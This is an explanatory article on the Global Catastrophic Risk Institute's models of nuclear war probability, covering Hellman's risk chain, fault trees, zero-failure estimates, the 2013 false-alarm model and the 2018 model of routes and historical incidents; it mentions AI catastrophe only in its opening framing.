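# The Global Catastrophic Risk Institute's models of nuclear war probability and their use in estimating AI catastrophe

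## How can anyone estimate the probability of a catastrophe with almost no past cases?

The Global Catastrophic Risk Institute (GCRI) is a nonprofit, nonpartisan think tank that studies events that could badly damage or destroy human civilization. According to GCRI, Seth Baum and Anthony Barrett founded it in 2011 after meeting at a Society for Risk Analysis conference. They and their colleagues built two models of how nuclear war could begin. They also used the same method to study how artificial superintelligence, meaning AI significantly more intelligent than humans in all respects, might cause a catastrophe.

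Barrett, Baum and Hostetler (2013), in *Analyzing and Reducing the Risks of Inadvertent Nuclear War*, estimated how likely US or Russian leaders are to mistake a false alarm for a nuclear attack and launch missiles in response, and how much certain precautions would lower that probability. Baum, de Neufville and Barrett (2018), in *A Model For The Probability Of Nuclear War*, tried to cover every route to nuclear war they could find. They mapped 14 scenarios and listed 60 historical incidents, but did not estimate the overall probability, which they thought would take "considerable guesswork".

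Estimates of the probability of nuclear war are useful for decisions such as setting alert levels. Some nuclear-armed states keep their missiles ready to launch at short notice. Many people believe that this deters attack, but it also makes a mistaken launch more likely. Baum and colleagues point out that the right alert level depends on how the probability of an attack compares with that of a mistaken launch, so anyone who sets an alert level is already relying on some estimate of both, however vague. In a 2016 paper for RAND, a US research organization, Barrett wrote that the United States did not appear to have a consistently used method for assessing the risk of war by mistake.

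An inadvertent nuclear war begins when a state wrongly believes that it is under nuclear attack and launches what it thinks is a counterattack. Barrett and colleagues distinguish this from a deliberate first attack, where the attacker acts on accurate information, and from an accidental or unauthorized launch, where safeguards fail and a weapon fires or explodes without direction from leaders. In an inadvertent war, the safeguards may work perfectly, because the leaders order the launch themselves. Deterrence does little to prevent such a war, since a leader who believes the missiles are already in the air thinks deterrence has already failed. The categories can overlap in real cases. For example, a state that practises brinkmanship deliberately raises the risk of a mistaken or accidental launch to frighten its opponent.

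### Why counting past wars fails

People usually estimate how often something happens by counting past cases. Road crashes kill about 1.25 million people a year out of a world population of 7.6 billion, so the average person's risk of dying in one is about 1 in 6,000 a year. Baum and colleagues tried the same division on nuclear war. One nuclear war, the Second World War, had occurred in the 72 years since nuclear weapons were invented, which gives a rate of 1 in 72 a year. They gave four reasons to distrust this estimate.

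The Second World War, the only nuclear war so far, was a peculiar case. It began before anyone had nuclear weapons and ended with only one country possessing them, so the United States could use the bomb without fear of nuclear retaliation. Those conditions cannot recur. But Quigley and Revie (2011) note in *Estimating the Probability of Rare Events* that traditional statistical procedures give an estimate of zero when there are no past cases. Excluding the war would therefore produce an estimate of zero, which few people would accept.

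The risk also changes over time, which an average over seven decades doesn't show. Some experts thought, for example, that the risk of war between NATO and Russia rose during the Ukraine crisis of 2013–2015. And if one or two Cold War near misses had gone a little differently, the count of nuclear wars would now be two or three instead of one.

The remaining reason is that people can only look back on a history they survived. A large enough nuclear war would leave few people, or none, to study how often such wars happen, so anyone who looks back is bound to find none, whatever the odds were. Baum and colleagues conclude that the true rate is probably higher than the record suggests. The argument is strongest for wars that would end civilization, and much weaker for a small exchange that most of the world would live through.

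Setting the Second World War aside lowers the estimate of 1 in 72, while accounting for near misses and survivorship raises it, and current events could raise or lower it. So there is no obvious way to adjust the estimate.

A long peace also puts only a loose upper limit on the annual probability of war. Barrett and colleagues considered the 37 years from 1975 to 2012, which passed without an inadvertent US–Russia war. If the probability of such a war each year were p, the probability of 37 years without one would be (1 − p)^37, which falls below 5% only when p exceeds about 0.08. At the usual 5% significance level, the 37 years of peace therefore rule out annual probabilities above about 8% but not lower ones.

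### Rates and probabilities

The GCRI papers work with annual rates, which are different from probabilities. An annual rate, written λ (lambda), is the average number of events of one type expected per year. It can be greater than 1, since false alarms, for example, might occur 100 times a year on average. A probability is the chance that a particular thing happens, such as at least one war in the next ten years, and it cannot exceed 1.

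To get from one to the other, cut a period of t years into a great many short slices, m of them. Each slice has a chance of about λt/m of containing an event, so the chance that every slice is empty is (1 − λt/m)^m. As the slices shrink this approaches exp(−λt), where exp is the exponential function. The chance of at least one event is whatever remains:

P = 1 − exp(−λt)

| Annual rate λ | At least one event in a year | In a decade | In a century |
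|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 9.5% | 63% | 99.995% |
| 1/72 | 1.4% | 13% | 75% |
| 0.01 | 1.0% | 9.5% | 63% |

When an event's annual rate is low, it nearly equals the annual probability, so many writers use the terms interchangeably. Over longer periods, the rate and the probability differ more. A rate of 0.1 per year means one event per decade on average, yet more than a third of decades would pass without any.

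The formula assumes that events occur independently and at a constant rate (a Poisson process). Nuclear danger has not been constant. Martin Hellman, an emeritus professor of electrical engineering at Stanford, defends the assumption for forecasts because nobody can tell when the next crisis will come, but he concedes that it fits the past poorly. In a later book chapter, he estimated that the worst month of the 1962 Cuban missile crisis probably accounted for more than 10% of the total risk in 66 years of nuclear deterrence, though it made up 0.13% of the time.

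### Hellman's chain

If the final event has no usable record, some of the steps that lead to it may have one. Engineers who assess nuclear power plants have long worked this way. They break a meltdown into component failures, estimate each separately and combine the results, a practice known as probabilistic risk analysis. In 2008 Hellman applied it to a full-scale war growing out of a crisis over Cuba. His chain has four steps, and all four must happen:

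annual rate of war = (rate of initiating events) × P1 × P2 × P3

P1, P2 and P3 are conditional probabilities: each is the chance that a step happens given that the previous one did. P1 is the chance that an initiating event becomes a major crisis, P2 is the chance that the crisis leads to the use of a nuclear weapon, and P3 is the chance that this use grows into full-scale war.

| Input | Value | Basis |
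|---|---|---|
| Initiating events per year | 0.06 | History: three in 50 years |
| P1, event becomes a crisis | 0.33 | History: one of the three |
| P2, crisis leads to nuclear use | 0.1 to 0.5 | Judgement |
| P3, nuclear use becomes full-scale war | 0.1 to 0.5 | Judgement |

With both inputs set by judgment at their lowest values, the product is 0.06 × 0.33 × 0.1 × 0.1, or about 0.02% a year. With both at their highest, it is about 0.5% a year. Hellman compared this with a modern nuclear plant, whose catastrophic failure rate he put below 0.0001% a year. He argued that living under nuclear deterrence was as dangerous as having at least 200 to 5,000 such plants built around one's home.

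In *Optional Reading on Risk Analysis and The Cuban Missile Crisis*, a handout for his Stanford students, Hellman (2012) explains where the inputs came from. The three initiating events were the American missiles placed in Turkey from 1961, President Reagan's threat in the 1980s to reimpose a naval blockade of Cuba, and the US plan for missile defences in Eastern Europe. Only the missiles in Turkey led to a crisis. Baum and colleagues object that three events are a very small sample, and that with slightly different luck there might have been one or five. They would have preferred ranges for the historical inputs as well.

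They are right about the sample, but the number of initiating events matters less than it seems because it cancels out. Three events in 50 years, multiplied by one crisis per three events, gives one crisis in 50 years. If Hellman had counted five events and the same single crisis, the result would still be one in 50. Together, the two historical inputs therefore show only that there was one crisis, the Cuban missile crisis, in those 50 years.

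To estimate P2, Hellman used the judgments of officials involved in the 1962 Cuban missile crisis. President Kennedy put the chance of war "somewhere between one out of three and even". His national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy, thought it was around 1%, and another adviser, Douglas Dillon, saw no real risk of a nuclear exchange. Hellman discounted the two advisers' views because none of Kennedy's circle knew that Soviet submarines near Cuba carried nuclear torpedoes, and they gave little thought to the battlefield nuclear weapons that Soviet forces had on the island. His argument is reasonable but open to dispute, since Baum and colleagues cite one account of the best-known submarine incident in which an officer narrowly prevented a nuclear launch and another in which the crew never came close. Hellman also admits that the officials may have meant war in general rather than the first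 use of a nuclear weapon.

Replacing the 10% at the bottom of the range with Bundy's 1% reduces the lowest estimate from 0.02% to 0.002%. Hellman calls his result a lower bound because he left out every other way a nuclear war could start. Leaving those out does make the estimate lower, but it could still be too high if the value used for P2 or P3 is too high.

### Fault trees and simulation

A chain covers only one route, so Barrett and colleagues used a fault tree to cover several at once. A fault tree is a diagram that starts from an unwanted outcome, called the top event, and works down to the combinations of events that could cause it. The two main kinds of link are AND gates, which require every event below them to occur, and OR gates, which require at least one. Hellman's chain amounts to a single AND gate.

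The arithmetic is simple with rates. Suppose, with invented numbers, that serious false alarms occur twice a year, that one in ten reaches a country's leaders, and that the leaders respond to one in a hundred of those by launching missiles. An AND gate joins these conditions, so their values multiply: 2 × 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.002 wars a year. Suppose also that a second, independent route to the same war has a rate of 0.001 a year. An OR gate joins the two routes, so their rates add, giving 0.003 wars a year. Probabilities cannot simply be added this way, because two routes with a 60% chance each would total 120%. By the formula above, a rate of 0.003 a year means a 0.3% chance of war in a year and about 3% in a decade.

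Multiplying probabilities at an AND gate is correct only if each probability is conditional on the steps before it. Leaders may be more likely to believe an alarm during a crisis, for instance. If so, multiplying the chance of a crisis by the peacetime chance of a launch gives too low a result. Barrett and colleagues handled this by modeling crises and calm periods as separate branches, and assumed that their inputs were otherwise uncorrelated.

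Nobody knows the inputs to these models precisely. Hellman multiplied all the lowest values and then all the highest, which gives the outer limits of the result but not how likely the values between them are. Monte Carlo simulation estimates those likelihoods. A computer draws a random value for every input from its range, calculates the result, and repeats the process thousands of times; Barrett and colleagues used 10,000 runs. In Hellman's chain, if P2 and P3 are independent and equally likely to fall anywhere between 0.1 and 0.5, the average result is about 0.18% a year, and nine runs in ten land between roughly 0.05% and 0.4%. Extreme results are rare because they require both inputs to be very low or both very high. The simulation adds no information about nuclear war beyond the chosen ranges, and different ranges would give a different spread.

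### Steps that have never failed

Some steps in a fault tree could have happened in the past but never did. For example, no leader has launched nuclear missiles in response to a false alarm. Hellman used judgement to estimate the probabilities of such steps. Barrett and colleagues used a formula called the zero-failure estimate, from Bailey's *Estimation from Zero‐Failure Data* (1997). Bailey had found it in use only in explosives testing, to estimate how likely a material is to explode when it has not done so in any trial.

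The derivation is short. Let p be the unknown chance of failure on each occasion. Before seeing any evidence, treat every value of p from 0 to 1 as equally likely; statisticians call this starting assumption a uniform prior. If the chance of failure is p, then the chance of getting through n occasions without one is (1 − p)^n. Values of p that made the safe record likely gain weight, and values that made it unlikely lose weight, in proportion to (1 − p)^n. The area under that curve between 0 and 1 is 1/(n + 1), so multiplying by n + 1 makes the total probability come to 1:

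f(p) = (n + 1)(1 − p)^n

The mean of this distribution after n safe occasions, the integral of p × f(p) from 0 to 1, is 1/(n + 2). This is one third after one safe occasion, about 8% after ten, and about 1% after a hundred.

The nuclear record contains about one case in which a false alarm reached leaders and they did not launch. In 1995 Russian warning systems picked up a Norwegian scientific rocket that looked like a possible submarine-launched missile, and Russia's leaders decided against a counterattack. Barrett and colleagues' *Appendix and Supplement* counts this as the single applicable case in a period of low tension, so n = 1 and f(p) = 2(1 − p). It finds no case of a false alarm reaching leaders during a US–Russia crisis, so for crises n = 0, the uniform prior is unchanged, and the mean chance of a launch is one half.

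Those numbers look high because of the uniform prior. It places half of its weight on values above 0.5, which means assuming at the start that leaders are as likely as not to launch on more than half of all such alarms. Hardly anyone believes that. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems* (Winkler, Smith and Fryback, 2002) uses a medical case to show how much the prior matters. A new contrast agent for X-rays had caused no serious reactions in 167 patients. A uniform prior gives a mean risk of 1/169, or about 0.6%. When Winkler and colleagues started instead from the known risk of the older agent, 0.15%, they got 0.022%, less than a twenty-fifth as much. With one trial instead of 167, the estimate depends almost entirely on the prior.

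The overestimates also multiply along an AND gate. If two steps in a row each have a true chance of 1 in 100 and one safe trial, the zero-failure means give 1 in 9 for the pair, while the true chance is 1 in 10,000. Barrett and colleagues acknowledge that their method probably overstates some inputs and is better suited to giving a range than a best estimate. They add that their fault tree leaves out many ways a war could start, which would bias the total downward. Nobody knows whether the two errors come close to cancelling.

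Erring on the high side when estimating the probability of nuclear war can make another risk look too small. Winkler and colleagues give a good example of this problem from Smith's own family. His newborn daughter was the first baby to test positive in a screening programme for metabolic disorders, after about 13,000 correct negatives. Using a cautious upper bound for the test's false-positive rate understated her chance of having the disorder, giving 1.8% instead of the 5.3% from a best estimate. Similarly, a planner setting alert levels who overstates the chance of a mistaken launch, to be on the safe side, can make a failure of deterrence look less important than it is.

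## How did the 2013 model estimate the chance of war by false alarm?

The 2013 model traces a false alarm from the first sensor reading to a president's decision whether to launch. It is based on the US warning system, in which satellites detect the hot exhaust of a rising missile and radars detect the missile in flight. Weather, stray animals and a faulty computer chip have all set off alarms, so the system looks for events that both kinds of sensor detect.

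Barrett and colleagues describe three conferences that a warning must pass through before it can lead to a launch order. When one sensor system detects a possible attack, the North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD) holds a Missile Display Conference, at which operators look for an innocent explanation. Nearly all alarms end there. If a second sensor system backs up the first, NORAD calls a Threat Assessment Conference and rates its confidence in the warning as high or low. A high rating normally requires confirmation from more than one radar, and it leads to a Missile Attack Conference, which brings in the president and the secretary of defense. They have to decide how to respond before the incoming warheads could prevent a coordinated response, and the time they have to do so is called the decision time. No US alarm is publicly known to have led to a Missile Attack Conference.

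A crisis lowers the evidence needed for a high-confidence warning. The article's supplement bases this on Bruce Blair's 1993 book on accidental nuclear war. Blair wrote that NORAD in effect gave equal weight to satellites, radars and strategic intelligence about the enemy's intentions, and that any two were enough for such a warning. In a crisis the intelligence already points to an attack, so a warning from one sensor is enough. NORAD also worried that saboteurs might disable a sensor just before a strike, and in a crisis it was prepared to count an unexplained outage as a sign of attack. Barrett and colleagues treated an alarm that operators could not explain in time as equivalent to such an outage. As a result, an alarm that would normally stop at the lowest conference can reach the highest during a crisis.

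They assumed that Russia's system works much like the American one. Earlier analysts had done the same, and the available alarm counts were American. Accounts of Russian procedure gave the assumption some support. According to these accounts, radar data alone could trigger a missile-attack signal in a crisis, though with somewhat stricter criteria for identifying targets. The two systems differ in known ways, and their real false-alarm rates may differ considerably.

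### The fault tree

The top event in the model's fault tree is a US or Russian missile launch in response to a mistaken warning. An OR gate beneath it joins two routes to launch, one in a calm period and one during a US–Russia crisis. On each route, an AND gate requires that an alarm is serious enough for a Threat Assessment Conference, that it is promoted to a Missile Attack Conference, and that leaders decide to launch. The model multiplies the rate of each kind of alarm by the chances of promotion and launch, then adds the results. The alarms include ordinary false alarms, acts of nuclear terrorism that look like an attack by the other country, and, during a crisis, unexplained low-level alarms.

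Analysts disagree about whether leaders would ever believe a warning that came outside a crisis, so Barrett and colleagues ran two versions of the model. In their base case, "Danger Calm", a launch can happen at any time, while in "Safe Calm" it can happen only during a crisis.

### The inputs

| Input | Values used | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Display conferences per year in each country | 43, 70, 78, 149, 186, 218 or 255, equally likely | US record, 1977–1983 |
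| Threat conferences per year | 0 (four chances in seven) or 2 (three in seven) | US record, 1977–1983 |
| Annual chance of a US–Russia crisis | 0 to 0.06, most likely 0.02 | Hellman's counts |
| Length of a crisis | 13 to 30 days | Cuban missile crisis |
| Chance of promotion to an attack conference | Zero-failure estimate | Number of past threat conferences |
| Chance of launch in a calm period | Zero-failure estimate, mean 1/3 | One case, in 1995 |
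| Chance of launch in a crisis | Anywhere from 0 to 1, mean 1/2 | No cases |

The number of crises per year has a triangular distribution, in which the likelihood rises steadily from the lowest value, zero, to the most likely, 0.02, and then falls steadily to the highest, 0.06. Zero allows for the possibility that such crises no longer happen. The 0.02 is based on counting the Cuban missile crisis as the only real crisis in 50 years, and the 0.06 on counting all three of Hellman's initiating events. The average is about 0.027 crises a year, which at an average length of three weeks gives about 14 hours of crisis per year.

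In an average crisis, the two countries together would hold about 17 display conferences but have only about a one in ten chance of holding a threat conference. Most of the modeled danger in a crisis therefore comes from minor alarms that operators fail to explain in time.

For nuclear terrorism, the authors used a 2005 survey of security experts by US senator Richard Lugar, in which the most common answer put the chance of a nuclear attack somewhere in the world at 5% over ten years. They had no data on how likely such an attack was to hit the United States or Russia, to look like a missile attack, or to convince the people assessing it that it was one, so they let each of those chances range from 0 to 1. Terrorism still hardly affected the result. In the base case, the median rate of mistaken attack conferences from terrorism was 0.0006 a year, against 0.01 from ordinary false alarms.

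The launch estimate for calm periods rests on one case, the Norwegian rocket of 25 January 1995. US and Norwegian scientists launched it to study the northern lights, and the Russian alert reached President Boris Yeltsin's nuclear briefcase. A former CIA official called this "the single most dangerous moment of the nuclear missile age", but Russia Matters' *This Week in History* (2020) disputes that and reports that officials in Moscow soon realized the mistake. The US European Command notes that accounts differ on how close Yeltsin came to authorizing an attack, but says the consensus is that he saw no basis for one. Barrett later wrote that the historical record does not clearly show that top Russian leaders ever believed the rocket was a submarine-launched missile.

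If the rocket never put Russia's leaders to a real test, the incident was less alarming, but the model's estimate of the risk goes up. The number of safe cases falls from one to zero, which raises the mean chance of a launch in calm periods from one third to one half.

The incident also fits awkwardly with the model's estimate of the chance of promotion. The 2013 paper counts the rocket as roughly equivalent to a Missile Attack Conference, yet it estimates the chance of promotion with a formula for events that have effectively never happened. With the same uniform prior, counting one promotion instead of none would double the mean chance of promotion, and therefore double the rate of launches from ordinary alarms in calm periods.

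### Why a few minutes matter so much

How often do operators fail to explain an alarm in time? Barrett and colleagues assumed that most alarms are cleared up quickly and a few drag on, in a pattern that makes the chance of an alarm still being open

exp(−decision time / mean resolution time)

They assumed a mean resolution time of 1 to 6 minutes, most likely 3.5. The decision times came from a 1986 study by Wallace, Crissey and Sennott. The table below applies the formula to the most likely values for a crisis.

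| Country warned | Apparent attack | Decision time (minutes) | Alarms still unexplained |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Land-based missile | 20.25 | 0.3% |
| Russia | Land-based missile | 16 | 1% |
| United States | Submarine missile | 3.25 | 40% |
| Russia | Submarine missile | about 0 | nearly 100% |

A land-based missile takes long enough to arrive that operators can usually find the fault behind a false alarm in time. A missile from a submarine close to the coast would arrive much sooner, so a false alarm that seems to show one is likely to remain unexplained when time runs out. The result is sensitive to both the time available and the mean time needed to resolve an alarm. With 16 minutes available, raising the mean resolution time from 3.5 minutes to 6 increases the share of alarms left unexplained from 1% to 7%.

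The decision times are uncertain. EUCOM reports that Russian doctrine gave Yeltsin ten minutes from detection in 1995, when the apparent threat was a submarine missile. Barrett and colleagues count decision time only from when the evidence is strong enough to act on, so the two figures may be compatible. But if Russian operators had ten minutes to decide, the share of unexplained alarms in the bottom row would be about 6%.

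### Results

The figures below come from the published article, whose authors rounded them to one significant digit to avoid overstating their precision. The 90% range leaves out the lowest 5% and the highest 5% of the simulated results.

| Annual probability of inadvertent war | Launch possible at any time | Launch possible only in a crisis |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.02 | 0.01 |
| Median | 0.009 | 0.003 |
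| 90% range | 0.0002 to 0.07 | 0.00001 to 0.05 |
| Median if one side moves its submarines away | 0.005 | 0.001 |
| Median if both sides do | 0.003 | 0.0003 |
| Median if one side is off alert half the time | 0.007 | 0.002 |
| Median if both sides are | 0.005 | 0.001 |

In the base case, the mean estimate is 2% a year and the median is about 0.9%. The mean is higher because a minority of runs gave very high values. The top of the base-case range is 350 times the bottom, and in the crisis-only version it is 5,000 times the bottom.

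Crises account for roughly half of the base-case mean, although they occupy only about 14 hours of an average year. Many writers on nuclear risk concentrate on crises for this reason. The other half comes from calm periods, and Barrett and colleagues concluded that peacetime practice would also be worth changing if leaders might believe a warning in peacetime.

The researchers tested two ways to reduce this risk. One, from a 2003 RAND study, is for each country to keep its missile submarines far enough from the other's coast that their missiles would take as long to arrive as land-based ones. This would cut the crisis-only median by nine tenths, but the base-case median by only two thirds, because longer decision times don't prevent launches in calm periods. The benefit depends on each side believing that the other's submarines have moved away. The measure would also create a new danger,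 because a country used to distant submarines would be easier to surprise with a close one.

Pavel Podvig, a specialist on Russian nuclear forces, made the other proposal, which was to take missiles off alert part of the time without letting the other side know when. In the model, a false alarm cannot cause a launch while a country is off alert. Each country accounts for half the risk, so if one is off alert half the time, the risk falls by about a quarter, and if both are, it falls by about half. These reductions follow almost directly from the assumption that being off alert prevents a launch. The harder problem is keeping the off-alert periods secret, because a side that learned to detect them would know when to attack.

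### How far the numbers can be trusted

Barrett and colleagues found that the result was most sensitive to uncertainty in decision times, the number of threat conferences, the split between apparent land-based and submarine attacks, and the chance that leaders would launch. For the split and for the chance of a launch in a crisis, the model treats every value from 0 to 1 as equally likely, in effect assuming no knowledge of either.

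Fewer threat conferences, and so a lower rate of false alarms, did not lower the 2013 model's estimate of the risk in proportion. This is because the zero-failure formula gives a higher chance of promotion when there are fewer past alarms that went no further.

A simplified calculation for calm periods, using averages alone, shows how strong this can be. The two countries together average about 1.7 threat conferences a year, or 63 over the 37 years from 1975 to 2012. The mean chance of promotion is then 1/65, and the mean chance of launch is 1/3:

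1.7 × 1/65 × 1/3 ≈ 0.0087 launches a year

Halving the number of alarms in both the past and the future gives 0.0085. The alarm rate nearly cancels out, much as the number of initiating events did in Hellman's chain. The result is close to 1/(3 × 37), so it depends mainly on the length of the quiet record and the assumed one-in-three chance of a launch. The alarm counts are the best data in the model, but at least in this simplified form they contribute very little to the estimate for calm periods.

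For crises, dividing the model's 0.01 false-alarm wars a year by its 0.027 crises a year gives nearly 0.4 wars per crisis, though the figures are so heavily rounded that the unrounded ratio could be anywhere from 0.2 to 0.6. This is close to Kennedy's estimate of the chance of war of any kind in 1962, and far above Bundy's estimate of 1%. It seems too high for false alarms alone, since they are only one of several ways a war could start. The most likely cause is the assumption that a president who receives a high-confidence warning in a crisis has a 50% chance of launching.

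The alarm counts were also old. They covered seven years and ended three decades before the article appeared, because NORAD stopped releasing them in the mid-1980s. Sensors and procedures may have changed since then. The authors also assumed that alarms occur at random, independently of crises and of one another. But terrorists might choose to strike during a crisis, and the extra military activity in a crisis could set off alarms. Either would make the true risk higher than the model's estimate.

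The model omits several routes to war, including unauthorized launches and conventional wars that escalate. The authors thought their figures for crises and nuclear terrorism were probably too high, and they advised readers to give more weight to ranges and trends than to particular values.

The 37 years of peace were a weak check on the total because they rule out only annual probabilities above about 8%. They are consistent with the model's mean of 2%, but also with one in a million. The authors conceded that many readers would find even 8% implausibly high. The peace was also not an independent test, since the model's zero-failure estimates already relied on it. The authors also compared their median with Hellman's estimate that deterrence fails at about 1% a year. But Hellman's estimate covered war from all causes, whereas they had modeled only one, and they had taken their crisis input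 from him.

Graves (2019), in *Time to Nuclear Armageddon*, objected more directly that 7% is "clearly not plausible" as a constant annual probability. At that rate, the chance of at least one nuclear war in the 70 years after the first Soviet test in 1949 would have been 1 − 0.93^70, or 99%. The calculation is correct, but 7% is the top of the model's uncertainty range, and only one simulated result in twenty was higher. At a constant rate, the chance of war over 70 years would be 47% using the median of 0.9% and 76% using the mean of 2%, so seven decades without nuclear war would be unremarkable in the first case and fairly lucky in the second. Graves's argument is a good reason to distrust the upper end of the range, but it does not refute the estimate.

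### Barrett's 2016 follow-up

Three years later, Barrett's RAND paper *False Alarms, True Dangers?* added some of the missing routes. It contains three fault trees without numbers, one of which is a simpler version of the false-alarm tree.

The second tree dealt with a conventional war near Russia's borders. For a strategic nuclear launch to follow, US and Russian forces must be fighting, a US action must cross a threshold at which Russia uses a tactical nuclear weapon, and the exchange must escalate. The US action could be deliberate but have unforeseen consequences. Barrett gives the example of NATO aircraft bombing Russian command posts, as standard Western doctrine recommends, and Russian leaders taking this as an attempt to disable their nuclear forces. The US action could also be a mistake, such as hitting the wrong target.

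The third concerned Perimeter, also known as Dead Hand, a Soviet-built system for retaliating after an attack has killed the country's leaders. Western analysts disagree about how much of it the Soviet Union deployed. By most accounts it is switched on only in a crisis. It then monitors for signs of a nuclear explosion and for a loss of contact with the leadership, and if it detects both, an officer in a bunker can order a launch. A terrorist bomb or a meteorite near Moscow, together with a communications failure, might produce the same signs. But Perimeter could also make war less likely, because leaders who trust it to retaliate for them have less reason to launch on an unconfirmed warning.

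Barrett also described how the inputs to the false-alarm model might be changing. Russia had no working early-warning satellites from 2014 until November 2015, when it launched one. Poor coverage makes false alarms harder to rule out. He also wrote that events in Ukraine since mid-2014 might have raised the likelihood of a conventional conflict between Russia and US allies or partners.

### The crisis input since 2022

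In 2013 the authors could reasonably think they had set the chance of a crisis too high, since most of the record behind it came from the Cold War. Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022 makes that view harder to defend. Crowley (2026), in *Are Europe and Russia Slow-Walking to World War III?*, writes that dangerous rhetoric has been escalating on both sides for some time. Brookings' *Why Putin is again rattling the nuclear saber* (2026) argues that President Putin does not want a nuclear war and is raising the threat as a form of coercion.

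Counting the whole war in Ukraine as a crisis in the model's sense would be wrong. The crisis-only mean of 0.01 launches a year comes from about 14 hours of crisis a year, a rate of roughly six launches per full year of crisis. The war has lasted more than four years without a launch. Barrett and colleagues had in mind a few weeks of sharply raised nuclear alert, as in 1962, and they included no setting between that and calm, so neither setting fits a long war with repeated nuclear threats.

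The war could still make a 1962-style crisis more likely. If it had tripled the annual chance of one, for example, the crisis half of the mean would rise from 0.01 to about 0.03 and the total from 0.02 to about 0.04. The input might need to rise even if Putin does not want a nuclear war, because an inadvertent war can start without anyone wanting it. Barrett points out that a crisis can be one-sided. In 1983, Soviet leaders briefly thought a NATO exercise, Able Archer, was cover for a nuclear strike, while NATO did not see the situation as a crisis.

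## What can 60 historical incidents say about the probability of nuclear war?

False alarms between the United States and Russia are only one way a nuclear war could start. Baum and colleagues' 2018 model also covers the other routes, but they did not use it to calculate a probability because too many of the inputs would have been guesses. The calculation would require judging how close each past incident came to war, and experts disagree about that. They still maintained that the probability can be estimated in principle, and they offered the model and their list of incidents as a first step.

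The institute's paper defines nuclear war as a nuclear attack by one state on another. A terrorist bomb or an accidental explosion counts only if it leads to such an attack.

### Inclination and threshold

In the 2018 model, nuclear war begins when a state's inclination to use nuclear weapons exceeds its threshold for using them. Inclination is how much the people able to launch want to do so, and the threshold is how much they would have to want it before they went ahead. Wars, crises and false alarms raise inclination, though false alarms sometimes raise it on only one side. The threshold depends on leaders' attitudes, the international norm against nuclear use and the weapons available. Low-yield nuclear weapons may lower it, while fast, accurate conventional missiles may raise it by giving leaders an alternative.

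Nobody can observe inclination or the threshold directly, so the model gives each a range of possible values. The probability of war at any moment is the chance that inclination exceeds the threshold. As an invented example, suppose both follow independent bell curves with a standard deviation of 10 units, and inclination averages 20 while the threshold averages 60. The chance of war is then about 0.2%. If a crisis doubles the average inclination to 40, the chance rises to about 8%, more than thirty times as high.

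The threshold for using nuclear weapons also changes over time. During the Taiwan Strait crisis of 1954–1955, President Eisenhower said he saw no reason why small nuclear weapons "shouldn't be used just exactly as you would use a bullet". In an interview for the Future of Life Institute's *What Are the Odds of Nuclear War?* (2018), Baum said he had the impression that the taboo against using them had strengthened since then. If he is right, incidents from the 1950s make leaders seem more willing to use nuclear weapons than they are today.

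### Fourteen routes to war

The model has two main branches. In one, leaders know that they are not under nuclear attack and decide to strike first. They might do so in a direct war (where a nuclear-armed state is a main combatant), a proxy war (where it supports a state without nuclear weapons), or a crisis without fighting. Each of these can escalate deliberately or against everyone's wishes. In a conventional war with the Soviet Union, for example, NATO forces hunting submarines in the Barents Sea might have unintentionally threatened Soviet nuclear forces and so tempted Moscow to use them.

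The other branch is inadvertent war, in which the leaders' mistake may start with a false alarm or with a real nuclear explosion that was not an act of war.

| Branch | Route | Incidents listed | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intentional first strike | Direct war, intended escalation | 11 | Kargil War, 1999 |
| | Proxy war, intended escalation | 9 | Korean War, 1950–1951 |
| | Crisis, intended escalation | 9 | Berlin crisis, 1961 |
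| | Direct war, unintended escalation | 2 | Attack on the USS Liberty, 1967 |
| | Proxy war, unintended escalation | 0 | |
| | Crisis, unintended escalation | 3 | B-59 submarine, 1962 |
| False belief of attack | Unauthorized detonation | 4 | Soviet coup attempt, 1991 |
| | Detonation of a bomb built by a non-state group | 4 | Al Qaeda's search for uranium, 1993–1994 |
| | Accidental detonation on home soil | 3 | Goldsboro crash, 1961 |
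| | Accidental detonation on foreign soil | 0 | |
| | False alarm from a military exercise | 3 | Able Archer, 1983 |
| | False alarm from a nonmilitary event | 7 | Norwegian rocket, 1995 |
| | False alarm from human error | 3 | NORAD training tape, 1979 |
| | False alarm from a technical fault | 2 | Faulty computer chip, 1980 |

The total annual rate of nuclear war, λNW, is the sum of the two branches:

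λNW = λT × PT + λF × PF

Here λT is the number of events per year that could provoke an intentional first strike, and PT is the chance that any one of them does. λF is the number of times per year that a state wrongly believes it is under nuclear attack, and PF is the chance that it launches in response. International tension tends to raise all four. If it doubled each one, the rate of war would quadruple. The 2013 estimates cover only part of λF × PF, and only for two countries.

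Baum and colleagues expect deterrence to work best against the three routes in which escalation is intended. The other eleven all involve some kind of mistake, which they think raises questions about how reliable deterrence is. But the number of routes is weak evidence, because it depends on how finely they divided the routes. For instance, they separated human error from technical faults but grouped all crises together. The three intended routes also account for 29 of the 60 incidents. Baum said in the interview that he still had no good answer to whether deliberate or accidental war was the greater worry.

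### Three incidents

The list consists of the Second World War and 59 incidents that did not end in nuclear war. Around 27 October 1962, during the Cuban missile crisis, the US Navy dropped practice depth charges to force the Soviet submarine B-59 to the surface. The submarine carried a nuclear torpedo. Its crew had been unable to contact Moscow for two days and did not know whether war had started. By some accounts, the captain ordered the torpedo readied and another officer, Vasili Arkhipov, refused to allow a launch. The submarine's communications officer later said that Arkhipov helped calm the captain, but the crew never came close to firing deliberately. Sources also disagree on whether the officers had the authority to fire without orders from Moscow.

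The facts of the 1979 false alarm are clearer. On 9 November a technician mistakenly loaded a training tape of a Soviet attack into a working NORAD computer. Missile crews went on high alert and bombers prepared to take off. Radars and satellites showed no attack, and the threat assessment conference ended after six minutes. An analyst can see that a check against independent sensors stopped this alarm, and can try to estimate how often such a check would fail.

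On 24 January 1961, a US bomber lost a wing near Goldsboro, North Carolina, and two nuclear bombs fell to the ground. One broke apart on impact. The other stayed largely intact, but five of its six mechanical safety devices failed. An explosion would have led to nuclear war only if American leaders had blamed another state and retaliated, and the crash provides no evidence of how likely that was.

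Records like these can show how often events that could lead to nuclear war occur, and what prevented war each time. Because none of the 59 incidents ended in war, the records don't show how often such events would. There is also no common scale for comparing an officer's refusal, a sensor check and a safety switch.

### Gaps in the list

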